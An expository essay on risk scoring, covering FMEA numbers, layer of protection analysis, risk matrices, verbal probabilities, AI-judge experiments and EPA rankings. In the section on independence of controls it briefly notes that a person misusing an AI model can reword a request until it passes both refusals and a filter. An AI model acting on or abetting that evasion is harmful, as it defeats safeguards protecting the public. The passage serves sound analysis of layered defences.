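Engineers have long given numerical scores to individual failures. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a product or process could fail and decides which failures to prevent first. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) traces the method to a 1949 US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. One analysis can have hundreds of lines, so teams need a way to choose among them.

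The team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection, where 10 means that nobody could catch the failure in advance. The risk priority number is the product of the three ratings, so it runs from 1 to 1,000. It would be proportional to expected loss if the severity rating were proportional to the size of the harm, the occurrence rating to the chance that the failure happens, and the detection rating to the chance that it goes undetected.

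Wheeler (2011) points out in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 distinct risk priority numbers. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019) add in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers in Failure Modes, Effects* that these numbers are very unevenly distributed. The highest is 1,000, followed by 900, 810 and 800. The numbers 60, 72 and 120 can each result from 24 different combinations.

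The risk priority number can give the same score to failures that differ enormously in how much harm they do. Wheeler describes two car faults that both score 360 and each affect about one vehicle in three. One makes the car dangerous without warning, and engineers have a moderately high chance of catching it at the design stage. The other is a flaw in fit and finish that they can't catch at that stage. Gaps and ties are not serious faults in themselves, and expected loss has ties too, because a 1% chance of losing $100m and a 10% chance of losing $10m both come to $1m.

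Such ties arise because the ratings are ordinal. In one traditional version of the occurrence scale, a 10 means that at least half of all items fail, a 9 means one in three, a 3 means one in 15,000, and a 2 means one in 150,000. If severity and detection stay the same, lowering the occurrence rating from 10 to 9 reduces the risk priority number by exactly as much as lowering it from 3 to 2. But the step from 10 to 9 prevents a failure in about one item in six, and the step from 3 to 2 in about six items per 100,000. A manager who compared two such controls by how much each lowered the score would treat them as equal, although the first prevents nearly 2,800 times as many failures.

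The severity scale has a similar problem. Krisper notes that it combines four kinds of effect: annoyances, the loss of secondary functions, the loss of primary functions, and danger to people. A 10 can mean a death, while a 2 can mean a defect that customers barely notice, so it makes little sense to treat the 10 as five times as bad.

Krisper also objects that better detection can greatly lower the score without making the hazard less severe. This objection is weaker, because catching a fault before the product leaves the factory lowers the chance that anyone gets hurt. Detection therefore belongs in the calculation, but as a probability rather than a label from 1 to 10.

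Several researchers have proposed other formulas. One adds the three ratings, which makes sense if the scales are logarithmic. Ciani and colleagues consider duplicates this formula's main weakness, since it produces only 28 different totals and up to 75 combinations of ratings share the same one. If the scales are truly logarithmic, though, tied risks would be roughly the same size, so the ties would matter little. Ciani and colleagues conclude that none of the alternatives they compared fixes every problem without adding new ones, and that the traditional formula is still suitable in many real cases.

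Wheeler would do no arithmetic with the ratings. The team rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 5 and writes the ratings in that order as a three-digit code. Sorting the codes from highest to lowest puts the most severe failures at the top. This is valid for ordinal scales, but it gives severity absolute priority. A failure coded 511, which is extremely severe but very rare and easy to catch, ranks above one coded 455, which is almost as severe, happens constantly and escapes every check.

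### Why the car industry changed its method

In 2019 the car industry's main handbook replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority". VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) lists this among the main changes. The North American industry group AIAG (2019) published the new edition jointly with its German counterpart, VDA, because suppliers to both markets had been using two different sets of rating tables.

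The team assigns a high, medium or low action priority by looking up the combination of ratings in a table that covers all 1,000 possibilities, instead of multiplying the ratings. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. In presentation slides, AIAG and VDA (2019) explain that the old formula weighted the three factors equally and could not distinguish between the different combinations that score 80.

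Barsalou gives an example of two failures with the same risk priority number, 120. The first, with a severity of 10, an occurrence of 6 and a detection rating of 2, threatens life or limb, but the company has an excellent way to catch it. The second, rated 2, 6 and 10, is almost unnoticeable, but the company has little or no way to catch it. The action priority is high for the dangerous failure and low for the trivial one.

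Careful users of the earlier method already overrode the score when necessary. The method itself required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its score (Quality Digest, 2020). The new table builds this kind of judgement into the method by assigning a level to each combination of ratings directly, without treating the ratings as measurements.

However, the table sorts 1,000 combinations into only three levels, so a team with fifty high-priority failures can't tell from the levels which to fix first. Barsalou also explains that the levels show how urgently the team should act, not how large a risk is. At high priority, the team must either improve its controls or record a strong reason why the present ones are enough. At medium priority, it should do one or the other, and at low priority it doesn't have to do anything.

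Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings to see whether the change would save work. A company that had been acting on every score of 100 or more would have just as many failures to deal with if it now acted on high and medium priorities, and fewer only if it acted on high priorities alone. Neither the old number nor the new level includes the cost of an improvement or how much harm it would prevent.

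### Scoring a control by how often it fails

The chemical industry uses layer of protection analysis to score the controls themselves, with numbers that can validly be multiplied. An industry centre for process safety and several companies, including Dow, developed the method in the 1990s. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) illustrates it with a fuel tank that might overflow while a ship is filling it.

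The analysis starts with an event that could cause the accident. In Chambers's example, staff connect the wrong tank in one of every 200 transfers, and the site makes 50 transfers a year. Without any protection, this mistake could cause an overflow 0.25 times a year, or once every four years.

The analyst then multiplies this frequency by each protective layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer doesn't work when needed. Suppose an alarm fails one time in ten and an automatic shut-off fails one time in a hundred. The frequency falls to 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00025 a year, or once in 4,000 years. If this is still above its target, the company adds a layer or improves an existing one.

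Most accidents have several possible causes, so the analyst should add up the frequencies for all of them. Chambers warns that some companies look only at the cause that needs the most protection. If four causes would each make a tank overflow once in 4,000 years, the tank will overflow about once in 1,000 years. A company that studied only one of those causes would think the tank was four times safer than it is.

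A probability of failure on demand is an absolute score with a true zero, so it can support the spending calculation. Halving the shut-off's failure probability would halve the frequency of this kind of overflow.

The estimates are usually too rough for fine comparisons, though. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *LOPA* describes the method as using order-of-magnitude estimates to check whether the layers meet a company's standard for tolerable risk. The method is better suited to deciding whether a tank needs another layer than to choosing between two improvements that differ by 30%.

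Engineers often turn the result into a safety integrity level, which determines how rigorously a company must develop and operate an automatic protection system. Each level covers a tenfold range of failure probabilities. A level 1 system fails between one in 10 and one in 100 of the times it is needed, a level 2 system between one in 100 and one in 1,000, and so on up to level 4. Unlike many colour bands, these levels have numerical limits, but systems at the same level can still differ widely. A system that improved from one failure in 11 to one in 90 would cut the accident frequency by a factor of about eight and stay at level 1.

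### The assumption of independence

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. For the two layered controls that each miss 10%, multiplication gives a combined miss rate of 1%, but the true rate is 5.3% if half of their misses are shared.

The method has strict rules to prevent this error. AIChE lists independence first among the core attributes of a protective layer. Teaching material from Purdue University requires a layer to be independent of the event that starts the accident and of the other layers, and to reduce the risk at least tenfold. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy whose staff helped write the method's textbooks, argues in *More Issues with LOPA From the Originators* that the simplified arithmetic is valid only if analysts follow the rules.

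A layer must be independent of the cause it guards against. In the tank example, the alarm uses the same gauge that staff use to monitor the filling. If staff connect the wrong tank, the alarm may still warn them in time. But if the gauge sticks at a low reading, staff will keep pumping and the alarm won't sound. The alarm should therefore get credit against the first cause but not the second, so giving it a single score would be wrong.

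Real analyses have broken these rules. After an overfilled tank exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, the safety regulator collected analyses from similar sites. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of them in detail. Some handled dependence between causes and protective layers inconsistently. Others split a cause into several parts, each with its own probability, and assumed that the parts were independent, which could make the accident look unrealistically rare. For example, if an operator skips each of three checks one time in ten, multiplication gives one chance in a thousand of skipping all three, but the real chance may be higher because an operator tired enough to skip one check may well skip the others.

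The rule that a layer must reduce risk tenfold has the opposite flaw. It gives no credit to a safeguard that stops 80% of accidents, although removing that safeguard would make accidents five times as frequent. The rule is a sensible precaution for deciding whether a plant is safe enough, but a company that used it to divide its budget would see no benefit in improving this safeguard until it stopped 90% of accidents.

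It is also harder to make controls fail independently against people than against faulty equipment. A gauge is no more likely to stick when the shut-off is broken. But someone trying to misuse an AI model can keep rewording a request until it gets past both the model's refusals and the filter, and can then reuse that wording. A control's failure rate on ordinary test requests could therefore be much lower than its failure rate against that person, and multiplying two such rates would overstate the combined protection even more.

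## Experiments on people using the formats

A correctly calculated score doesn't help people who misread it, and a crude score may do little harm if people treat it as crude, so experiments are needed to show how people use each format. Psychologists have tested people with matrices, colours, words for probabilities, rankings and ratings. Computer scientists have recently run similar tests on AI models that grade text.

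### Reading a matrix and comparing risks on it

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 members of the British public. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out chance results afterwards.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people read about imaginary flood risks. They saw the risks on a standard five-by-five matrix, on a matrix with square cells, on a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grow as the risk rises, or in a short paragraph. Each step up either scale meant a fivefold increase.

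Participants answered eight basic questions, such as how likely risk A was, and 18 harder ones that required them to compare risks. Some of the harder questions resembled spending decisions. For example, after reading about a local government's flood work, participants had to say which risk's likelihood had fallen the most.

People could read the standard matrix but had trouble comparing risks on it. On average, they got 6.80 of the 8 basic questions right, but only 7.60 of the 18 comparisons. People who read the text got 7.21 comparisons right, a difference small enough to be chance. Only people who used the logarithmic matrix, who averaged 7.75, did significantly better than those who read the text, and the difference was still small.

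The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the numbers on the scales. Some people saw levels labelled 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups learned that each level was five times the one before. The explanation of the levels was either in a separate key or built into the axes or text. The table gives the average number of correct comparisons out of 18:

| Format | Explanation of levels | Labels 1 to 5 | Labels 1 to 625 |
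|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | Separate key | 7.60 | 10.32 |
| Standard matrix | Built in | 7.84 | 10.86 |
| Logarithmic matrix | Separate key | 7.40 | 10.10 |
| Logarithmic matrix | Built in | 8.36 | 11.05 |
| Text | Separate key | 7.23 | 10.91 |
| Text | Built in | 7.09 | 9.19 |

Across all formats, the new labels raised the average from 7.61 to 10.39, a much larger effect than the matrix itself had. People who read text with the new labels and a separate key did better than every matrix group except one.

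The new labels probably helped because they show how unequal the steps are. On a scale from 1 to 5, a drop from 4 to 3 looks the same as a drop from 3 to 2. With the new labels, those drops become 125 to 25 and 25 to 5, so the first is visibly five times as large. The labels also make it easy to see how many times more likely one risk is than another, but the improvement remained large when Sutherland and colleagues left out the questions that asked for this comparison.

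Labels like these would also improve the scores that English hospitals get by multiplying row and column numbers. Suppose likelihood and severity both rise fivefold at each level, so the labels are 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Under the hospitals' method, a risk at likelihood level 2 and severity level 3 scores 6, while one at likelihood level 5 and severity level 1 scores 5. With the new labels, the first risk scores 5 × 25 = 125 and the second scores 625 × 1 = 625, which correctly reflects that the second is five times as large.

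Participants who had used matrices before also benefited from the new labels, though somewhat less, with their average rising from 7.88 to 9.92. But even the best group in the table got about seven of the 18 comparisons wrong, although each involved only two risks, an easier task than a manager faces with a full register.

The first experiment also asked people three times whether a city should reduce the likelihood of a flood or its impact. The options cost the same, and each lowered the risk by one level, so both would divide the expected loss by about five. People chose to reduce the impact in about 55% of answers, and the format made no difference. Preferring to reduce the impact isn't necessarily a mistake, since some people may give extra weight to disasters.

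### Crossing a colour boundary

In the example of the four AI risks, spending $1m on D (harmful action by internal AI agents) turns it from red to yellow. Spending the same sum on B (cyber misuse) removes twice as much expected loss but changes no colours. Proto, Recchia and colleagues (2023) tested whether colours distort choices like this one in *Do Colored Cells in Risk Matrices Affect Decision-Making and Risk Perception?*

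The two randomised studies used forced-choice questions, which made people pick one of two risk reductions, and willingness-to-pay questions, which asked how much they would pay for a reduction. The willingness-to-pay questions matter because they can show whether people value a reduction more when it changes a colour. People who do could pass over a better reduction, while those who use colour only to choose between equally good reductions lose nothing.

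Proto and colleagues found what they called preliminary evidence that people overvalue risk reductions that cross a colour boundary. The effect was stronger, or appeared only, among highly numerate people. The Winton Centre's *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet from the same Cambridge research group, points out that these are the people most likely to use risk matrices. It recommends leaving out colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

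These findings are stronger evidence that the bias exists than that it does much harm. A slight preference for changing colours would mostly affect choices between nearly equal purchases, where the wrong choice does little harm. The bias would have to be strong to make a manager choose D over B.

Removing the colours might also solve only part of the problem. On a colourless version of the AI grid, spending on D would still move D down a row, but spending on B would not move B. Readers might overvalue D's move too, though they would be less likely to if they also saw how far each probability had fallen.

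The shade of a colour can also affect decisions. In *Transparent Risks Revisited*, Matzen (2025) ran three experiments in which people saw the risk of a wildfire and decided whether to evacuate. The payoffs made evacuating the better choice once the probability of fire reached 40%. People evacuated more often when the same risk appeared in darker colours, so changing the palette could change decisions even if no boundary moved.

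### Words for probabilities

Many assessments describe likelihood in words such as "unlikely" or "very likely". The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that one person might take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another might take it to mean at least 75%. Several earlier reviews found that each person uses the words fairly consistently, though some studies dispute this.

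Official definitions differ too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares several scales. "Likely" means 66% to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60% to 90% for NATO. The IPCC's range for "likely" includes "very likely", which starts at 90%.

Budescu and colleagues asked people what probabilities they thought the IPCC's words meant. According to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, the answers often disagreed with the probability ranges in the IPCC's own table. They varied widely, ranges for different words overlapped, and some people reversed the order of the words. Giving people the table helped only slightly. In a later study across 24 countries, *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), Budescu and colleagues had more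 success putting the numerical range beside the word each time.

People also tended to read the words as closer to the middle of the scale than the IPCC intended, so they underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. This could badly distort the assessment of rare catastrophes. Risk A in the AI example, biological misuse, has a yearly probability of 0.1% and a loss of $150bn. If a report called it "very unlikely" and a reader took this to mean 5%, the reader would calculate an expected loss of $7.5bn a year instead of $150m. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" covers everything up to 10%, so even a reader who knew the definition couldn't rule out 5%.

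The severity of a harm can also influence how likely it sounds. *Verbal probabilities* notes that how people interpret vague terms depends on how memorable or severe the consequences are. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* found a similar effect among professional weather forecasters in Southeast Asia, who gave higher likelihood categories to events they considered more severe. The effect appeared in every country studied and was just as strong among forecasters with more experience of risk matrices.

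If assessors do this, a matrix counts severity twice. For example, they might put A in the 1–10% band instead of the band below 1% because biological misuse would be so terrible. A would then turn red, even though spending another $1m on it would reduce risk less than spending the money on any other item on the list.

An assessor can show uncertainty by writing a range such as "0.2% to 20%". Defenders of words argue that numbers can create an "illusion of rigor", as *Verbal probabilities* puts it. This is a reasonable objection to a single precise figure, but a word or a band on a matrix also hides the uncertainty.

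In *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*, Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz (2025) had healthcare professionals assess the same scenarios on an ordinary matrix and on a diagram where they could express uncertainty by marking a range for both likelihood and impact. The two methods gave systematically different results, especially for probabilities, and the results also varied between occupational groups. The format can therefore change an expert's answer, but the study can't show which answer was closer to the truth because nobody knew the true probabilities.

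Organisations that use such diagrams have to combine the ranges that several experts give. *A comparative overview of aggregation methods of a graphical risk assessment*, a related study of critical infrastructure, compares ways to do this and checks them against a conventional assessment.

### Agreement on order and disagreement on amounts

People might find it easier to rank things than to give each one a value. The best-known evidence comes from research on punitive damages, the money an American jury can make a company pay as punishment. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) gave about 900 people eligible for jury service in Texas short descriptions of personal-injury cases. Some rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was or how severely a court should punish it, on scales from 0 to 6. Others chose an amount of punitive damages in dollars.

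People largely agreed about which cases were worse, but the dollar amounts they awarded for the same case varied enormously. Kahneman and colleagues argued that the dollar scale has no upper limit or reference point, so each person has to invent a way to turn outrage into money. People disagreed much less when they rated cases from 0 to 6, so the study is stronger evidence against unanchored amounts than for ranking.

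Assessors who disagree about amounts may still divide a budget the same way. Suppose one assessor says that the next $1m would remove $12m of expected loss from B, $8m from C, $6m from D and $3m from A. Another values every harm ten times as highly and says $120m, $80m, $60m and $30m. Both would spend on B first, then C, and could disagree only about whether a purchase is worth its price.

The disagreement becomes serious when different people value different risks. If the second assessor values only D and the first values the rest, D will appear to offer $60m and B only $12m, so the company will choose D. AI companies often have separate specialists for biology, cybersecurity and other dangers, and these teams could easily disagree about what counts as a large loss. A company can reduce this problem by having the same people value all the losses, or by having the assessors agree on a few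 reference cases first.

### Judging options separately or side by side

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, showed that people can reverse their preferences when they see options together. In one experiment, people said how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the smaller and $20 for the larger. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the smaller and $27 for the larger.

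Hsee's explanation is that few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect. The number of entries influences people only when they have another number to compare it with.

Safety controls also have features that are hard to judge without a comparison. A manager who reads that a filter misses 2% of attempts may not know whether this is good, but will notice that the filter caused an embarrassing failure last month. Seeing the filter beside one that misses 8% would make the miss rate easier to use. Relative scores have this advantage, and so do absolute scores when readers see the options together in a table.

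Comparing numbers helps only if they matter to the decision. Listing expected losses side by side would make D, the largest of the four AI risks, look like an even better purchase.

### Risk managers ranking risks

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for groups of people to rank risks. Participants receive a short description of each risk, covering the same features, such as expected deaths and how well scientists understand the danger. They rank the risks individually and then discuss them as a group.

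In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tested the method on 218 risk managers. The managers ranked health and safety risks at a fictional middle school. They also said how much each feature of the risks mattered, and the researchers used those weights to calculate a second ranking.

The two rankings were reasonably consistent, and different people and groups produced similar results even when they disagreed about the importance of particular features. Both consistency and agreement were weaker for one set of risks. The managers were satisfied with how their groups reached decisions.

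The result is stronger than one from untrained volunteers giving quick answers, because the participants were professionals who had good information and time to discuss it. But it doesn't show that the rankings would lead to good spending. Managers could all agree on the correct sizes of the four AI risks and still rank the best purchase last.

None of these experiments tested people who decide how to spend money on AI safety. Most participants were members of the public. The risk managers, weather forecasters and healthcare workers had relevant professional experience, but none of them had to choose between controls whose costs and effects the researchers knew.

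### AI judges that see differences where none exist

Companies and researchers often use AI models to grade text, including answers written by other models. Like a human assessor, an AI judge can score each answer separately or pick the better of two. Researchers can repeat the same comparison many times and add differences they know are irrelevant. But AI judges may not make the same mistakes as people, and several of the models in these studies are now old.

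In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open AI models judge pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. When the models scored each answer separately on a scale of 1 to 7, 85% to 93% of pairs tied. When they compared the two answers directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

In another test, Tripathi and colleagues rewrote a judge's less preferred answer to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering, without changing its content. This changed the judge's preference in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored each answer separately.

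Some of those changes might have involved answers that were already almost equally good. But confident writing also misled the judges when one answer was clearly worse. The researchers took answers that broke one or two formatting instructions and made them sound more assertive. Direct comparisons then became much less accurate, while separate scores remained about as accurate as before.

Replacing one answer in a set of three can also reverse the order of the other two. In tests by Tripathi and colleagues, this happened in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the arrangement. A forced ranking of safety controls could have the same weakness, with the order of two controls depending on what else is on the list.

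AI models used as judges can give different verdicts on the same pair of answers. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts on a pair differed from its most common verdict on that pair. For about a quarter of the pairs, more than 20% differed. Yet when the same models scored the answers separately, both sets of answers averaged over nine out of ten.

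Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were similar in quality, so the judges would probably be more consistent on pairs where one answer was obviously better. On the chosen pairs, it took 11 repetitions on average for the majority verdict to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50.

The order of the options can also affect the verdict. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) asked models which of two texts was more relevant to a search, then swapped the texts and asked again. Between 24% and 45% of the pairs ended in a tie because the two verdicts conflicted. When a model gave the same verdict both times, it was right in at least 85% of cases. Swapping the order is an easy way to find comparisons that deserve less trust, and an organisation could also try it with human assessors.

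### AI judges that miss real differences

Separate scores have the opposite weakness, because they can hide real differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 different scores, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. A numerical scale can therefore have as much range compression as a colour scale if the assessor uses only a few of the numbers.

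Landesberg then compared the two formats on 7,000 pairs of answers. With separate scores, 60% of the pairs tied, but only 4% tied when GPT-5 judged the answers side by side. The side-by-side format also led to much better choices. When the separate scores tied but the reference scores showed a real difference, GPT-5 nearly always picked a winner in the side-by-side format and was right 78.5% of the time.

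Landesberg measured the judge's choices by "recovery", the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieved. Always choosing the best answer would give 100%. The judge recovered 21% when it scored answers separately and 61% when it compared them directly. Some of the pairs were easy, which raised the overall figures, and direct comparison didn't always help as much when the judge chose among four answers.

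The same measure works for safety spending. Choosing one of the four $1m purchases at random removes an average of $7.25m of expected loss, while the best choice removes $12m. Choosing D because it is the largest risk removes only $6m, which is worse than choosing at random and gives a recovery of −26%. Researchers could show the same four risks to groups of managers in different formats and compare each group's recovery, which would test how the formats affect the decision that matters, which purchase to make.

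Landesberg's study also shows how a score can look more useful than it is. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from GPT-5 giving higher scores on prompts that had better answers in general, which doesn't help anyone choose between answers to one prompt. Similarly, a risk score could separate catastrophic dangers from trivial ones well but be little use for choosing between the few purchases a company is considering.

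### A better order or a better cut-off

Direct comparison doesn't always produce a better ranking. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) used an older model, GPT-4o-mini, to assess 232 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. In one method, the model read each abstract and rated the paper from 1 to 10. In another, it compared pairs of abstracts, and the researchers turned the results into scores with the Elo system used to rate chess players.

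The two methods ordered the papers about equally well, with rank correlations with human reviewers' scores of 0.42 for separate ratings and 0.41 for Elo. But the separate ratings were much too generous, with 97% of them between 6 and 8. With an acceptance threshold of 6, separate ratings would have rejected only 4% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6, compared with 66% for Elo.

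Most of Elo's advantage came from where its scores fell on the scale. In a larger test on 11,513 papers, Huang and Zhou moved each method's cut-off so that it rejected the same share of papers as the human reviewers did. Separate ratings then agreed with the human decisions slightly better than Elo did, with about a quarter as many calls to the model. A real user would have to estimate how many papers to reject before making this correction.

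Several differences between the studies by Landesberg and by Huang and Zhou could explain their conflicting results. Landesberg used a stronger model to compare answers to the same question, which makes small differences easier to see. Huang and Zhou's model had to compare papers on unrelated subjects from their abstracts. Safety controls could resemble either case, because some are easy to compare, such as two filters for the same kind of request, and others have little in common, such as a filter and a lock on a server room.

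| Measure | Separate scores | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Preference changes after a change of style (Tripathi and colleagues) | 9% | 35% |
| Ties between equally good answers (Tripathi and colleagues) | 85–93% | 2–7% |
| Ties across all pairs (Landesberg) | 60% | 4% |
| Recovery when choosing between two answers (Landesberg) | 21% | 61% |
| Rank correlation with human reviewers, 232 papers (Huang and Zhou) | 0.42 | 0.41 |

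Inconsistent comparisons matter less when the options are close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that AI judges are inconsistent mostly in close comparisons, which often matter least for recovering the correct ranking. Similarly, mixing up two nearly equal purchases in a safety budget does little harm.

If a misleading feature makes a $6m purchase look better than a $12m one, the mistake is far more expensive, and repeating the comparison won't correct it if the judge is misled every time. Someone comparing two proposals for safety controls could reduce this danger by first rewriting both in the same plain style, or by removing everything except their costs and estimated effects.

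## How the formats have performed in engineering, government and software security

Researchers can hold everything except the format constant in an experiment, but the participants usually have little at stake. Records from real organisations involve actual money and harm, but laws, politics and bad data also influence where the money goes, so a poor result may have little to do with how anyone scored the risks. Petroleum engineers, the US government and software security teams have all left useful records, but only the security teams can routinely check their scores against what happened next.

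### Thirty papers on oil and gas risks

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined how petroleum engineers use risk matrices. They searched the industry database OnePetro for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and found 527 papers, 407 of them from 2000 or later. Of these, 68 recommended matrices as best practice and also showed one in use. Thirty remained after the researchers dropped papers that repeated the same example.

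These papers show what engineers recommended to each other. They don't show what companies then spent or how many accidents followed.

In one example, engineers considered three outcomes of a well losing drilling fluid into the surrounding rock. The worst was a blowout, an uncontrolled escape of oil or gas. They rated the probability and cost of each outcome from 1 to 6. Most of the 30 papers give higher ratings to more serious levels, so the highest product of the ratings ranks first, but five reverse the scale and rank the lowest product first.

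| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Product if 6 is worst | Product if 1 is worst | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $1m–$5m | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) | $1.2m |
| Well-control problems | 10% | $5m–$20m | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) | $1.25m |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20m | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) | $2.5m |

Reversing the scale moves the blowout from last place to first, although nothing about the well has changed. The expected losses in the table use typical costs of $3m, $12.5m and $50m, which Thomas and colleagues assumed elsewhere in the paper. The more common scale ranks the three outcomes in the reverse order of their expected losses.

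The reversal happens because, when two pairs of ratings have the same sum, the more even pair has the larger product. The ratings for well-control problems and a blowout both add up to 8, but 3 × 5 is more than 2 × 6. On the reversed scale, the more even pair still has the larger product, but a larger product now means a smaller risk. Adding the ratings gives the same order whichever way the scale runs, so a company could fix this fault and keep its matrix, although severe fluid losses would still rank first.

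The blowout's true rank depends on its cost, which the matrix doesn't record. A $20m blowout would have an expected loss of $1m, the smallest of the three, while a $50bn blowout, on the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo disaster, would have one of $2.5bn. Both get the same rating because the top band has no upper limit.

Thomas and colleagues also tested what happens when the limits of the bands move. They kept the lowest probability band at 1% or less and made each later limit a fixed multiple of the one before. With a multiple of 2.15, for example, the limits are 1%, 2.15%, 4.6%, 9.9% and 21.4%. The cost ratings stayed the same. These are the resulting products on the scale where 6 is worst:

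| Multiple | Severe fluid losses | Well-control problems | Blowout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| 2.20 | 24 | 20 | 24 |
| 2.25 | 24 | 20 | 18 |

With a multiple of 2.15, well-control problems rank first. With 2.20 they rank last, and with 2.25 the blowout ranks last. No engineer could justify choosing one of these multiples over the others, but the choice determines which danger the company deals with first.

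Ratings also make large differences look small. Thomas and colleagues measured this with a "lie factor", the percentage rise in the real quantity divided by the percentage rise in the score. In the drilling matrix, moving from a cost rating of 3 to 4 raises the score by a third, but the typical cost rises by 380%, from $625,000 to $3m, which gives a lie factor of 11.4. They report lie factors for nine papers, and each paper has a lie factor above 1 on at least one axis. In the most extreme case, the average was 96 for consequences and 5,935 for probability.

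Any logarithmic scale, including the one for earthquakes, has a high lie factor. This does no harm to readers who know how the scale works, but it becomes a problem when people multiply the ratings or treat equal steps as equal amounts of risk.

The 30 papers also defined the same words differently. One defined "frequent" as more than once a year and another as more than once in ten years. Every paper broke at least one of Cox's conditions for a consistent grid. In eight of them, the colours could rank a larger risk below a smaller one. For instance, a 5% chance of losing $250m might be yellow and a 45% chance of losing $25m red, although the yellow risk has the larger expected loss.

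When Bratvold presented the work in 2013, some practitioners replied that matrices were good communication tools despite these flaws. According to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*, Bratvold answered that using them means "we are having the wrong conversation". Neither side had data on how matrices affected decisions. Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that matrices improve risk management, but their survey didn't measure how much money matrices have wasted, because engineers who saw a blowout ranked last might have ignored the score.

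### The EPA's rankings and "worst things first"

For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 managers and experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked 31 environmental problems, covering nearly everything the agency worked on. They assessed each problem separately for cancer, other illnesses, ecological damage and effects on welfare, such as damage to crops and buildings. Because the data were limited, they relied heavily on professional judgement.

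The results didn't match the agency's priorities. Indoor radon, other indoor air pollution and global warming posed relatively high risks but received little of the EPA's effort. Hazardous waste sites received a great deal of effort, although the experts generally considered their risks medium or low. The report concluded that the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the estimated risks.

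Much of this mismatch came from the law. Congress had ordered the EPA to clean up hazardous waste and had created a fund, Superfund, to pay for the worst sites. The agency had much less authority over the air inside homes. A better ranking format would not have changed these laws.

The rankings were also a poor guide to spending. The experts ranked the risk that remained under existing controls, so a problem could rank low because the EPA was already spending heavily on it, as the report acknowledged. The experts also left out the cost and difficulty of reducing each risk. A manager deciding whether to move $10m from waste sites to radon could not have learned from the ranking how much risk would rise at the waste sites or fall in people's homes.

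The EPA's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the exercise in *Reducing Risk* (1990). It sorted ecological problems into broad groups, with habitat destruction and climate change in the highest and oil spills in the lowest. For human health, it named four relatively high risks: outdoor air pollution, workers' exposure to chemicals, indoor pollution and contaminated drinking water. It didn't rank the other health problems, because the data were too weak. The coarser format was sensible because a full ranking would have implied knowledge the board didn't have.

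The board recommended that the EPA concentrate on the greatest opportunities to reduce risk, which are not necessarily the greatest risks. But the public debate was mostly about dealing with the worst risks first. Finkel and Golding (1994) collected the arguments in *Worst Things First?*, which grew out of a 1992 conference organised by the research institute Resources for the Future.

Supporters of ranking argued that the EPA could not do everything at once, and that without an explicit comparison of risks, headlines and lobbying would drive its budget. Several critics wanted to start from solutions instead. Mary O'Brien, an environmental scientist, argued that ranking problems encourages people to decide which harms to tolerate before looking at the alternatives. The biologist Barry Commoner wanted to prevent pollution by changing how industries produce things. Nicholas Ashford, a technology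 policy scholar, argued for policies that push companies to invent cleaner technology.

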